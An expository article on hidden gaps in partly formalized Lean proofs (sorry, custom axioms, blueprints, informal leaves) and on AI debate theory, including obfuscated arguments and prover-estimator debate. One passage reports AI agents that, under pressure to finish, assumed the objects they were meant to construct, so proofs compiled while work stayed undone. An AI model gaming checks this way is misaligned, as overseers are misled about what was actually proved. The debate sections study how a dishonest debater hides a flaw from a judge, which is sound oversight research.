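# Hidden false steps in partly formalized proofs

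## What a partly formalized proof is

A partly formalized proof is a mathematical argument in which a computer has checked some of the steps and people have accepted the rest, usually because they appear in a published paper or because the author's prose looks convincing. Large arguments spend months in this state while a formalization project works through them, and some are never fully checked. This matters more as AI systems write more of the mathematics. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to write 126,367 lines of checked code in 63 days for a single theorem with a hundred-page proof. Hardly anyone will read that much code, so readers depend on the record of which steps the computer checked. The unchecked steps raise an older worry from AI safety research called the obfuscated arguments problem, in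 which a long argument for a false conclusion can contain a few false steps that neither its author nor its critic can locate.

### What the computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof, with the definitions, statements and proof all written as code. Proof assistants have certified the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026, *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*). The most relevant proof assistant here is Lean, which has a large shared library of proved mathematics called Mathlib.

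Much of Lean helps an author find a proof. Most of that software could contain bugs without doing harm, because its output goes to the kernel, a small core that accepts or rejects the finished proof. According to the online guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, trusting a Lean proof therefore means trusting the implementation of the kernel that checked it, not the rest of the software.

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem that passes. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that the marks mean the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and everything it imports. The marks appear even if one of those earlier theorems has no proof, so they don't establish that the new theorem is true. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its author intended. This matters most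 for the headline statement, the formal version of the main theorem, which people have to compare with the prose claim.

### How Lean records a gap

The usual way to leave a gap is to write `sorry` where a proof should go. Lean then prints a warning but treats the statement as proved, so later theorems can use it. Internally, `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`. An axiom in Lean is anything assumed without proof, and `sorryAx` is strong enough to prove any statement.

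Authors can also declare their own axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are consistent with the rest. Lean supplies three axioms that ordinary mathematics relies on, including a form of the axiom of choice. These are harmless, but an added axiom may not be. *Axioms*, another chapter of the Lean manual, gives a two-line example that postulates a false statement and derives 2 = 5, which the kernel accepts. A less obvious danger is an axiom that looks sensible by itself but contradicts the others. The chapter's example is a principle about functions on lists that programmers use to reason about certain languages. Combined with Lean's standard axioms, it leads to a contradiction.

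Custom axioms do have one use in a large project, which is to name each gap. In *Alias for sorry*, Dvořák (2022) asked Lean users how to tell one `sorry` from another, and Reid Barton suggested turning the unproved lemma into an axiom with the same statement. But Kyle Miller pointed out that `sorry` triggers a warning and that, as far as he knew, a new axiom could not be made to do so.

The third option is an explicit hypothesis. When a theorem T depends on a lemma H, the author can leave H unproved and prove "if H, then T". This is legitimate mathematics, and the proof of the implication is complete. But Lean doesn't flag the missing proof of H, because H is now part of the theorem's statement.

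The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. It detects the first two kinds of gap but not the third.

| How the author leaves the gap | Warning from Lean | What `#print axioms` lists | Where a reader finds the missing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | Yes | `sorryAx`, without saying which lemma lacks a proof | At the lemma itself |
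| Custom axiom | No | The axiom, by name | In the axiom's declaration |
| Explicit hypothesis | No | Nothing | In the theorem's own statement |

In the project of Lu, Deng and colleagues, agents under pressure to finish a proof sometimes replaced a construction they needed with an assumption that it existed. One lemma assumed the existence and main properties of the object it was supposed to construct. These proofs compiled, but they left the missing work to whichever theorem used the lemma next. On 29 April 2026, 114 of the 283 results the project had set out to formalize were still unsettled in their statements, proofs or dependencies, but the code contained only one explicit `sorry` placeholder, on the main theorem. When reviewers restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry`s rose from one to ten before it fell to zero on 23 May. That number is therefore a poor measure of how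 much remains unproved, at least when whoever writes the code has an incentive to reduce it.

### The blueprint

To see what a large argument still lacks, a reader needs to know which results depend on which. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, observes that ordinary papers signal dependencies with transitional phrases, so every reviewer has to reconstruct the argument's structure before checking it. A proof graph records this structure directly, with a node for each statement and arrows showing which statements each proof uses.

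In Lean projects the proof graph is called a blueprint, after leanblueprint, a tool by the mathematician Patrick Massot. The author writes the mathematics in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians already use, and adds tags that link a node to its Lean code, list the other nodes it uses, mark a piece as done in Lean, or mark a node as not yet ready to formalize. The software draws the graph from these tags. In the graph for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a problem in combinatorics, rectangles are definitions, ellipses are theorems, and an arrow runs from each item to any other item that needs it (Plus, *proof assistants part 2*).

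A node changes colour as it moves from prose to code:

- Orange means that the prose itself is not detailed enough to formalize, typically because earlier material is missing.
- Blue means that the node is ready for someone to write its statement or its proof in Lean.
- Green means that the Lean code for some part of the node exists. The shade and the position of the colour distinguish a finished statement from a finished proof.
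- Dark green, which Massot (2024), in *blueprint changes*, introduced, means that the node and everything it depends on are fully formalized.

The difference between green and dark green is easy to overlook. Suppose someone has proved in Lean that a + b = b + a, using the lemma (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1, and that the lemma's proof is still a `sorry`. The proof of the theorem is finished, but the theorem is not established because the lemma it uses is unproved in Lean. A project can be green almost everywhere, including its main theorem, and still depend on a few nodes that nobody has proved in Lean.

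With leanblueprint, people maintain the tags by hand, and the tags drift away from the code. Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*, built a tool that reads the arrows and the status marks off the Lean code instead. In their workflow, mathematicians first write a detailed exposition and label its dependencies. Lean experts then translate each statement, leaving `sorry` in place of the proofs. From that point LeanArchitect keeps the node's entry in the blueprint up to date while the experts replace the `sorry`s. (leanprover's *Verso Blueprint*, a newer tool from the organization behind Lean, also tracks progress from the code.)

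Converting existing projects to LeanArchitect revealed errors in their hand-made graphs. The blueprint for a formalization of Brownian motion was missing some arrows, which made a lemma look unused when it was in use. Another project had marked the status of its statements but not its proofs. If the node at the tail of a missing arrow has no checked proof, a reader would wrongly conclude that nothing important depends on that node.

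### Informal proofs and informal statements

A node can be informal in two ways. In the milder case, the statement is in Lean and only the proof is missing. In the other, the statement also exists only in prose. The tool *LeanArchitect* can convert a prose-only theorem into a Lean declaration with one `sorry` in place of the statement and another in place of the proof, according to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package registry. The declaration contains the theorem's name but not what it asserts.

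An informal statement is worse than an informal proof because it also affects later proofs that use the statement. If the statement is in Lean, the kernel can check every later proof that uses it, so the doubt is confined to that one claim. If it is in prose, the kernel can't check how later proofs use it, so the arrows leaving the node are informal too. Two later arguments may then read the same sentence in different senses without anyone noticing.

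Writing a statement formally also exposes mismatches that would go unnoticed in prose. In the project of Lu, Deng and colleagues, an early version of one lemma was meant to give a measurement close to a given one, but a trivial object on an unrelated space satisfied its Lean statement. The lemma compiled but could not supply the approximation that the next stage needed, and repairing the statement exposed the missing proof. In a prose proof, the next stage would probably have just cited the lemma.

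A machine can test a formal statement before anyone has proved it. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes an AI prover that works through a graph of lemmas and diagnoses each node it fails to prove as either false under its hypotheses or probably true but not provable by the system from the lemmas available. The diagnosis determines whether to restate the lemma or add intermediate steps. Zhu and colleagues encountered both problems in a smaller case, a version of Taylor's theorem in several variables. One AI system drafted the graph and a second tried to fill in the proofs, but three nodes remained unproved after a round of revision. The draft had used the wrong notion of derivative for a function on a closed interval, which made some intermediate lemmas false as written. Asking the first system to refine its draft had not reliably helped, and a person fixed the statements and finished the proofs.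 The list of unproved nodes had shown where to look, but not that the statements were at fault.

None of this ensures that a formal statement has the intended meaning. Zhu and colleagues also report a lemma, in a number theory project connected with a problem of Paul Erdős, that had an AI-written proof even though its formal statement had the wrong meaning. Terence Tao, one of the project's leaders, noticed because the graph showed that the proof used none of the surrounding lemmas, which it should have needed. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's warning that "definitions are more dangerous than proofs". A statement in Lean at least has a fixed meaning, which people can inspect and programs can test.

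### Leaves and the conditional theorem

An informal leaf is a node that the rest of the graph relies on but whose proof no machine has checked. It is called a leaf because the checked reasoning stops there. The node may have a long prose proof, but the kernel treats it as an assumption.

Some leaves are cited, which means they are justified by a reference to published literature. Formalizers can choose such leaves deliberately. When Buzzard won a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, his stated goal was to formalize its reduction to major results from the 1980s, according to *Formalizations in LEAN*, a 2023 blog post from the German mathematics programme SPP 2026. Those results, which other mathematicians have long used, would be assumed without a Lean proof, at least at first.

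Other leaves are sketched, meaning that their only justification is prose by the author of the present argument. Nobody else has read a sketched leaf before the argument appears, and if an AI system wrote the argument, the leaf may have had no human reader at all. A sketched leaf is false if the author made a mistake, but a cited leaf can be false even when the published theorem is correct, because whoever copied it into the graph dropped a condition or mixed up two conventions.

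Consider a proof graph of 60 nodes, with the headline theorem at the top. Of these, 48 are formal nodes, including the headline theorem, which means the kernel has accepted their statements and proofs. The other 12 are informal leaves, nine cited and three sketched. All 12 have statements in Lean, so the kernel has also checked every use that the formal nodes make of them. Some formal nodes rest on no informal leaf and would be dark green in a blueprint. The headline theorem would be only green, because it rests on at least one.

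This is a fairly ordinary size for a blueprint. *DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 blueprint projects with 3,805 nodes in total. The projects ranged from 6 to 525 nodes, with a median of 35 and a mean of 72. Informal nodes made up 28.3% of the total, compared with 20% in the 60-node graph, and only 14 projects had none. Real projects are probably less formal than these figures suggest, since the survey excluded those with too many missing Lean statements. However, many of the survey's informal nodes are unfinished work that somebody intends to complete, and they exist only in LaTeX, so their statements are informal too.

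Write $L_1, \dots, L_{12}$ for the leaves and $T$ for the headline theorem. What the kernel has established in the 60-node graph is

$$L_1 \wedge L_2 \wedge \dots \wedge L_{12} \Rightarrow T,$$

that is, if all 12 leaves are true, then so is $T$. This is a conditional theorem, and it is all that a partly formalized proof delivers. If the author wrote the leaves as hypotheses, the condition stands in the statement of $T$. If the author used `sorry` or custom axioms, the code states $T$ without any condition, and a reader has to run `#print axioms` to learn that there is one.

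A conditional theorem stays valid even when one of its conditions is false. Suppose the Lean statement of a cited leaf, $L_7$, omits a hypothesis from the paper and is therefore false. The kernel still accepts the same 48 nodes, and the blueprint shows the same colours. $T$ may be false, or it may still be true, perhaps because the correct version of $L_7$ would have been enough; the checked code is identical in both cases. Anyone who tried to prove $L_7$ in Lean would get stuck, but the project accepted it as a citation so that nobody would have to try. The original paper's referees could not have caught the omission either, because they read the statement with the hypothesis in place.

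## Theory from AI debate: why one false step can be impossible to locate

A false leaf such as $L_7$ would do little harm if careful critics reliably found it. AI safety researchers have studied when critics can do this, because they hope to supervise advanced AI systems by having one system criticise another's work in front of a human judge. Their theory covers arguments of every kind, and its results from 2025 and 2026 apply quite directly to mathematical proofs, where they are discouraging.

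### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One AI system answers a question and defends the answer, a second system attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. In the recursive version, the defender splits the main claim into a few subclaims that together imply it. The critic picks a subclaim it considers false, the defender splits that one, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds narrow an argument of a million elementary steps to a single step.

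*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the coder traces through the function to defend it. The critic then objects to one call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version it runs.

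*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a yes-or-no question that a circuit of $s$ logic gates can answer, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate. The other, the critic, names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate. But the model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows which gate to name.

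### The obfuscated arguments problem

Real critics have limited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trials of debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for other tricks, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but not for this one.

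The difficulty is that an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion resembles a certain kind of honest argument for a true one.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| Effect of a few flawed steps | They make the argument invalid | They would make it invalid, but there are none |
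| Random search for a flaw | Hopeless, because the argument is too large | Hopeless for the same reason |
| The critic's objection | There is a flaw somewhere, in an unknown place | The same |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Otherwise the opponent's failure to name a flaw would count in the argument's favour, and the judge could tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw.

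They also give a recipe for the dishonest debater, who starts with an answer to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would claim. The debater then asserts the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on whatever needs defending next. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument contains so many substantial false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

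The debater never needs to know which subclaims are false, so no one has to intend to deceive. An author who keeps assuming plausible lemmas until the proof closes does much the same thing. The AI agents in Lu, Deng and colleagues' project came close to this when they assumed the existence of objects they had failed to construct.

In formal logic the recipe becomes exact. Suppose $F$ is false, and pick a statement $A$ that is true with probability 50% as far as anyone can tell. Claim both

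$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

Together they imply $F$, and exactly one of them is false. If $A$ is true the second claim fails, and if $A$ is false the first one does. To defend $A$, pick another such statement $B$, unrelated to $A$, and replace $A$ with the two claims

$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

If $A$ is true, both of these are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on $B$. Treating $A \Rightarrow F$ the same way with a third statement $C$ gives four claims, exactly one of them false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

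Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could justify trust in an enormous argument by examining only a small part of it. They concluded that people should trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes problems whose step-by-step justifications are astronomically long. If their computing power is limited, the guarantee covers only MA, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof short enough for an efficient randomized checker to read.

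### No factor below X, none above X

The best-known example of an obfuscated argument concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

1. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number is composite. To justify the test, the debater proves that some lemma $L$ is true and that $L$ implies the test is always right when it identifies a composite number.
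2. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ such that, as far as either side can tell, a factor is as likely to lie below $X$ as above it. The argument is then that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above $X$, so there is none at all.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but not which. A debater who could always tell would be able to factor the number, by halving the range about a thousand times.
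4. The dishonest debater splits each range again. After twenty rounds there are about a million intervals, at most two of which contain a factor, and each interval is still far too large to search.
5. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest proof, namely that one of its steps must be wrong although nobody can say which.

Both arguments end in claims that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The judge can separate them reliably only by checking enough steps of the honest proof to establish that none is wrong. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can afford this doesn't need a debate. Both sides could write out their entire proofs and have a checker read every step. (They had in mind a machine-learning model trained to imitate a human reader, but the description also fits a proof assistant.)

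They did not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If so, the critic's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor in some interval is evidence of very little. One reader asked in the comments why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument, which seems possible for a short proof about a primality test. The example does show that two debaters can be certain an argument contains a flaw and still have no feasible way to find it, but not that a judge would be fooled.

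Barnes and Christiano thought their physics arguments were harder to tell apart, and mentioned that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Mathematics probably contains both kinds of case. A lemma that a specialist can test on small examples is like a step in the primality test proof, while a lemma about objects that nobody can compute is more like one of the intervals.

### Writing out the whole argument

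One reply to the problem is to give up recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, the defender must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes three moves:

1. The first debater writes a complete transcript of the reasoning, including a prediction of what a human would say wherever the reasoning calls for human judgment.
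2. The second debater points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step, asks a human at most one question, and decides.

The critic can now find a false step by going through the transcript line by line, since no line hides further reasoning. If the argument takes $T$ steps, the honest side does about $T$ steps of work, up to a logarithmic factor, even if its dishonest opponent does far more. The human workload does not grow with $T$. A variant covers problems where the defender has to find a solution and then justify it.

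An argument written in steps small enough for a person to follow can be too long for anyone to produce, even when an AI system solves the problem quickly with learned heuristics. Suppose the system's own reasoning takes $T$ steps and each would take another $T$ steps to explain to a person. The full transcript then has $T^2$ steps. In a two-level debate, the critic picks one of the system's steps and the defender expands only that one, so the transcript has about $2T$ steps.

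But this only reduces the work if the critic can tell which step to pick. The first debater can include questions that neither side can answer, and answer all of them correctly except one. The critic can then do no better than to have every step expanded, which brings the work back to $T^2$.

The same post explores a way for the critic to expose such a bluff. In the factoring example, the critic can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the first debater whether the product has a factor in some interval. The critic knows the answer, so it can catch a debater who only pretends to know. To do this, the critic must be able to generate problems together with their solutions, and these problems must look exactly like the real ones. The idea does not work in general, because for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, finding even one puzzle together with its solution is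 infeasible.

A fully formalized proof has the form that doubly-efficient debate requires. Every step is written out in enough detail for the kernel to check, and since checking a step takes little computation, the kernel can check them all without needing a critic to choose which ones to check. An informal leaf is a step that nobody has expanded to that level of detail.

### Giving probabilities instead of pointing to a flaw

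Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras keep the recursion but change the critic's task in prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong, which she can't do if she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

Before the first round, Alice states whether the main claim is true and Bob gives his probability that it is. The protocol draws a random verdict using Bob's probability and pays Alice a small reward if the verdict agrees with her. Each round then goes as follows:

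1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and works out whether the current claim would then be true.
5. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference and he loses it. If it differs in the opposite direction, she pays him.
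6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round starts from Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. The stakes grow by a constant factor $\rho$ each round.

Suppose Alice claims RSA-2048 has no factors and splits the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals. Bob can answer that some interval certainly contains a factor, but that any given interval has only about a 0.2% chance of containing one. These estimates are consistent with his view that Alice's main claim is false. Whichever interval she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.2 percentage points and she gains almost nothing. If she subdivides again, his error gets even smaller.

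The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of levels of subclaims.

**Completeness** covers an honest Alice. Suppose that she can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and that her way of splitting claims is stable in a sense explained below. Then, however powerful Bob is and whatever he does,

$$\text{Alice's expected payoff} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

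(The authors allow both assumptions to fail on a small fraction of questions.)

**Soundness** covers a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might adopt there is a Bob, not much more powerful than she is, who holds her average payoff down to

$$\text{Alice's expected payoff} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\text{her answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can reduce by doing more work. An Alice who gives the right answer only half the time therefore earns about half as much as an honest one. This holds even if her subclaims are obfuscated and unstable. If training finds the right kind of equilibrium, Alice ends up answering nearly all questions correctly.

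This Bob's computation grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}/\eta^2$ because he must track every combination of answers, and for $q = 10$ the factor $2^{3q}$ is already about a billion. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so he may do badly on a particular one. The proof shows only that he exists. It constructs him with a procedure that would need the true answers at every step and that, according to the paper, nobody could run. In practice, training would have to find him some other way.

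The main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, contained an error. The version given here is from the corrected paper of July 2026. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Why proofs get no benefit

The completeness half depends on stability, and for proofs this is where the trouble lies. Take a claim that rests on $q$ subclaims, and suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may be related to one another in any way. The claim is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every such pattern of errors,

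$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts produce only small doubts about the whole. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong (one sixth of all studies, out of two thirds). The most efficient way to do this is to pick that quarter at random. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is wrong with certainty, so $\rho = 4$ regardless of the number of studies.

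Now take a theorem that needs all $q$ of its lemmas, and suppose that all of them are true. Consider errors that strike one lemma at a time. With probability $q\varepsilon$ (for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/q$), exactly one lemma, chosen at random, gets the wrong answer. Each lemma is then wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, but the conclusion is wrong whenever any lemma is, so

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] = q\,\varepsilon .$$

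No pattern of errors can make the conclusion fail more often, because the chance that at least one lemma is wrong never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Therefore $\rho = q$ exactly. Independent errors would lower the failure rate only slightly. With ten lemmas and a 1% chance of error in each, the conclusion fails 9.6% of the time if the errors are independent and 10% if no two lemmas are ever wrong together.

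Suppose that Alice has a correct proof with ten lemmas. Bob can claim that the theorem is certainly false, that exactly one lemma is false, and that each lemma is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent. Whichever lemma Alice picks, Bob is off by only ten percentage points, and if he does the same with ten sublemmas, he is off by only one. After six rounds, the human judge confirms a step to which Bob gave a probability of 99.9999%. Alice gains more from this tiny error than Bob gained by lying at the start only if the stakes have grown at least tenfold each round, which means $\rho \ge q$. Bob is playing the dishonest critic from Barnes and Christiano's table, who insists that a sound argument has a flaw somewhere.

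Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, and the arithmetic bears this out. Checking everything means judging $q^d$ elementary steps. Training gets a useful signal after roughly $\rho^d$ debates. The difference is enormous for a robust majority and zero for a proof, as it is for three levels of claims that each split into 99:

| How the conclusion depends on its 99 subclaims | $\rho$ | Elementary steps, $99^3$ | Debates needed, about $\rho^3$ |
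|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, two thirds in favour | about 4 | 970,299 | about 60 |
| Majority vote, 50 in favour and 49 against | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

Splitting the proof differently doesn't help. Splitting into two lemmas at a time gives $\rho = 2$, but a proof with a million steps then needs twenty levels, and $2^{20}$ is again about a million.

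Bob's workload also grows with $\rho$. To tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one, his error $\eta$ must be smaller than the honest Alice's payoff of $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$. His computation grows as $1/\eta^2$, so it includes a factor of at least $\rho^{2(d+1)}$. With $\rho = q$, this factor exceeds the $q^d$ steps of the full argument, so the protocol would take more computation than reading the whole proof. Even a moderately stable argument may not benefit, since the protocol reduces the work only if $\rho^2$ is, roughly, smaller than $q$.

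A better protocol can remove this overhead but not the underlying barrier. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up that shares Brown-Cohen as an author, Alice states outright which subclaims are true. Bob then either objects that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random using weights he computes from the argument's structure. He doesn't need to know which of her answers are wrong. If her main claim is false, he moves to a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$ in each round, so about $\rho^d$ repetitions (times a logarithmic factor) almost certainly catch her. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works on every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

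Li and colleagues confirm that a conjunction of $n$ claims has sensitivity $n$, the highest possible value. If the rules set the limit on $\rho$ below $n$, an honest mathematician with a correct proof would lose immediately for offering such a fragile argument. They defend the rule by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgments. This is reasonable for social science, their main example. But every long mathematical proof is fragile in this sense, and people trust proofs because they expect each step to be much more reliable than a fuzzy judgment. It is unclear whether an informal leaf deserves that confidence.

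They also prove a lower bound. Suppose that a checker can learn whether an elementary step is correct only by asking, and can't see how the answer is produced. If the argument has sensitivity at least $\rho$ at every level, then for any checker that asks $m$ questions, there is some way of making the conclusion false that changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most $m/\rho^d$. For example, if a proof has a million separate steps, all of them needed, and a checker examines 100,000, then there is a false version that the checker is at most ten percentage points less likely to accept than the true one. The bound holds even if an honest critic helps and the whole argument is visible from the start.

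Dropping the second debater does not remove this obstacle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single untrusted prover and a verifier who can ask a human or a database a few questions. Their first method works if the conclusion still holds when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, and its most efficient version needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions. A conjunction of a million steps no longer holds if even one answer is wrong, so $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million and the verifier must again check about a million steps. Their second method is for questions whose answers follow a simple algebraic formula, which human judgments presumably do not.

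Independent evidence could rescue some arguments. If three separate arguments support a lemma and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this kind of voting to turn unstable arguments into stable ones. But their protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, so its safety then depends on that assumption. Most lemmas have only one proof, and several proofs from the same AI model, or several papers that cite the same source, could easily share a mistake.

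The prover-estimator debate paper suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for the fuzzier ones. This amounts to conceding that the protocol is the wrong tool for proofs. It also doesn't cover mathematical subclaims that have only a prose proof.

### How much of the problem the protocol solves

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the new protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten recursive methods. She also found the paper's title, which includes the words "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading and expected Brown-Cohen and Irving to change it, but the corrected version has the same title.

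Jacob Pfau, a researcher who had commented on drafts of the paper, asked why she wasn't more impressed. He suggested she might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, and she replied that she had always seen it that way. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, just as a referee who rejects all long proofs will never accept a false one. The hard part is accepting the sound arguments too, and she thought the protocol did not do this for the examples in the 2020 post.

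The two sides disagree less on this point than the title suggests. In their announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving credit the 2020 post with raising the need for stability, and they leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. In another thread, Barnes observed that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, and she gave proofs that need every step as an example. She was commenting on the first preprint, but the calculation of $\rho = q$ leads to the same conclusion for the corrected one.

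Irving did not dispute the exclusion, but added that stability is not enough, because Alice must also be able to answer all of her own subclaims. Without this requirement, one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that spreads each error over many places. The rewritten argument would be very stable, but neither debater could answer its questions.

He also told the commenter Gurkenglas that the two debaters must be the same model or similar ones, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may find arguments he cannot handle. This matters for AI-written mathematics because a human referee or an older model may have much less knowledge than the system that wrote the proof.

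Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments may rarely arise in practice, or a protocol may be able to recognize when the debaters can quickly tell which part of an argument is wrong. She thought the debaters could do this for the proof about the primality test, because high-level mathematical concepts let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct. They have no comparable way to tell which interval contains a factor. A mathematician who senses that a lemma is too strong to be true has the same kind of shortcut. The lower bound of Li and colleagues does not rule out such shortcuts. It shows only that some placement of the errors defeats a given checker, and the errors that people and AI systems actually make may be easier to find.

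## Theory of the partly checked graph: what the remaining leaves cost

Obfuscated arguments work because the critic has to locate the flaw. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes the same requirement in ordinary refereeing, where a reviewer who suspects a fatal error must find an explicit one to reject the proof convincingly.

A proof assistant moves this burden to the author. Its kernel rejects any step that comes without a proof, so nobody has to know which step is false. In Lean, the dishonest side of the factoring debate would have to prove both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and that it has none above it, and would fail on at least one. Likewise, an author could not prove all 1,024 claims in Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic example.

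A critic still has to search for false steps in any leaf that is accepted informally. The search may be longer than the graph suggests, because the prose behind a single sketched leaf can run to dozens of steps. If a leaf has thirty steps that are each 99.65% reliable, the leaf is 90% reliable, and a critic who doubts it has to search all thirty. The prose may also rely on results that are missing from the graph. Lean's compiler records every result that a formal proof uses. In a small example from *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the blueprint had four nodes and the compiler's graph of the same lemmas had seven. An informal proof has no such record, so its author may have left out an arrow to a doubtful result.

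### Putting numbers on the leaves

Take the 60-node graph again. The probabilities here are illustrative, and the first calculations assume that errors in different nodes are independent. If nobody has formalized anything and each node is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all 60 are correct is

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55.$$

Now suppose that the kernel has checked 48 nodes, which count as certain. Give the nine cited leaves a probability of 0.99 each and the three sketched leaves 0.9, since nobody but the author has examined them. The chance that all twelve leaves are true is

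$$0.99^{9} \times 0.9^{3} \approx 0.67.$$

The improvement is larger than it looks because the first figure is based on a generous 99% reliability for the three sketched nodes. At 90%, the figure for the unchecked graph would have been 0.41.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. Two leaves may come from the same paper, or one AI model may have written all three sketches. The last column of the table gives the full range across all possible patterns of dependence.

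| What nobody has checked formally | All correct, if errors are independent | Range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 nodes at 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| Nine cited leaves at 0.99 and three sketched at 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| Only the three sketched leaves | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Only the nine cited leaves | 0.91 | 0.91 to 0.99 |

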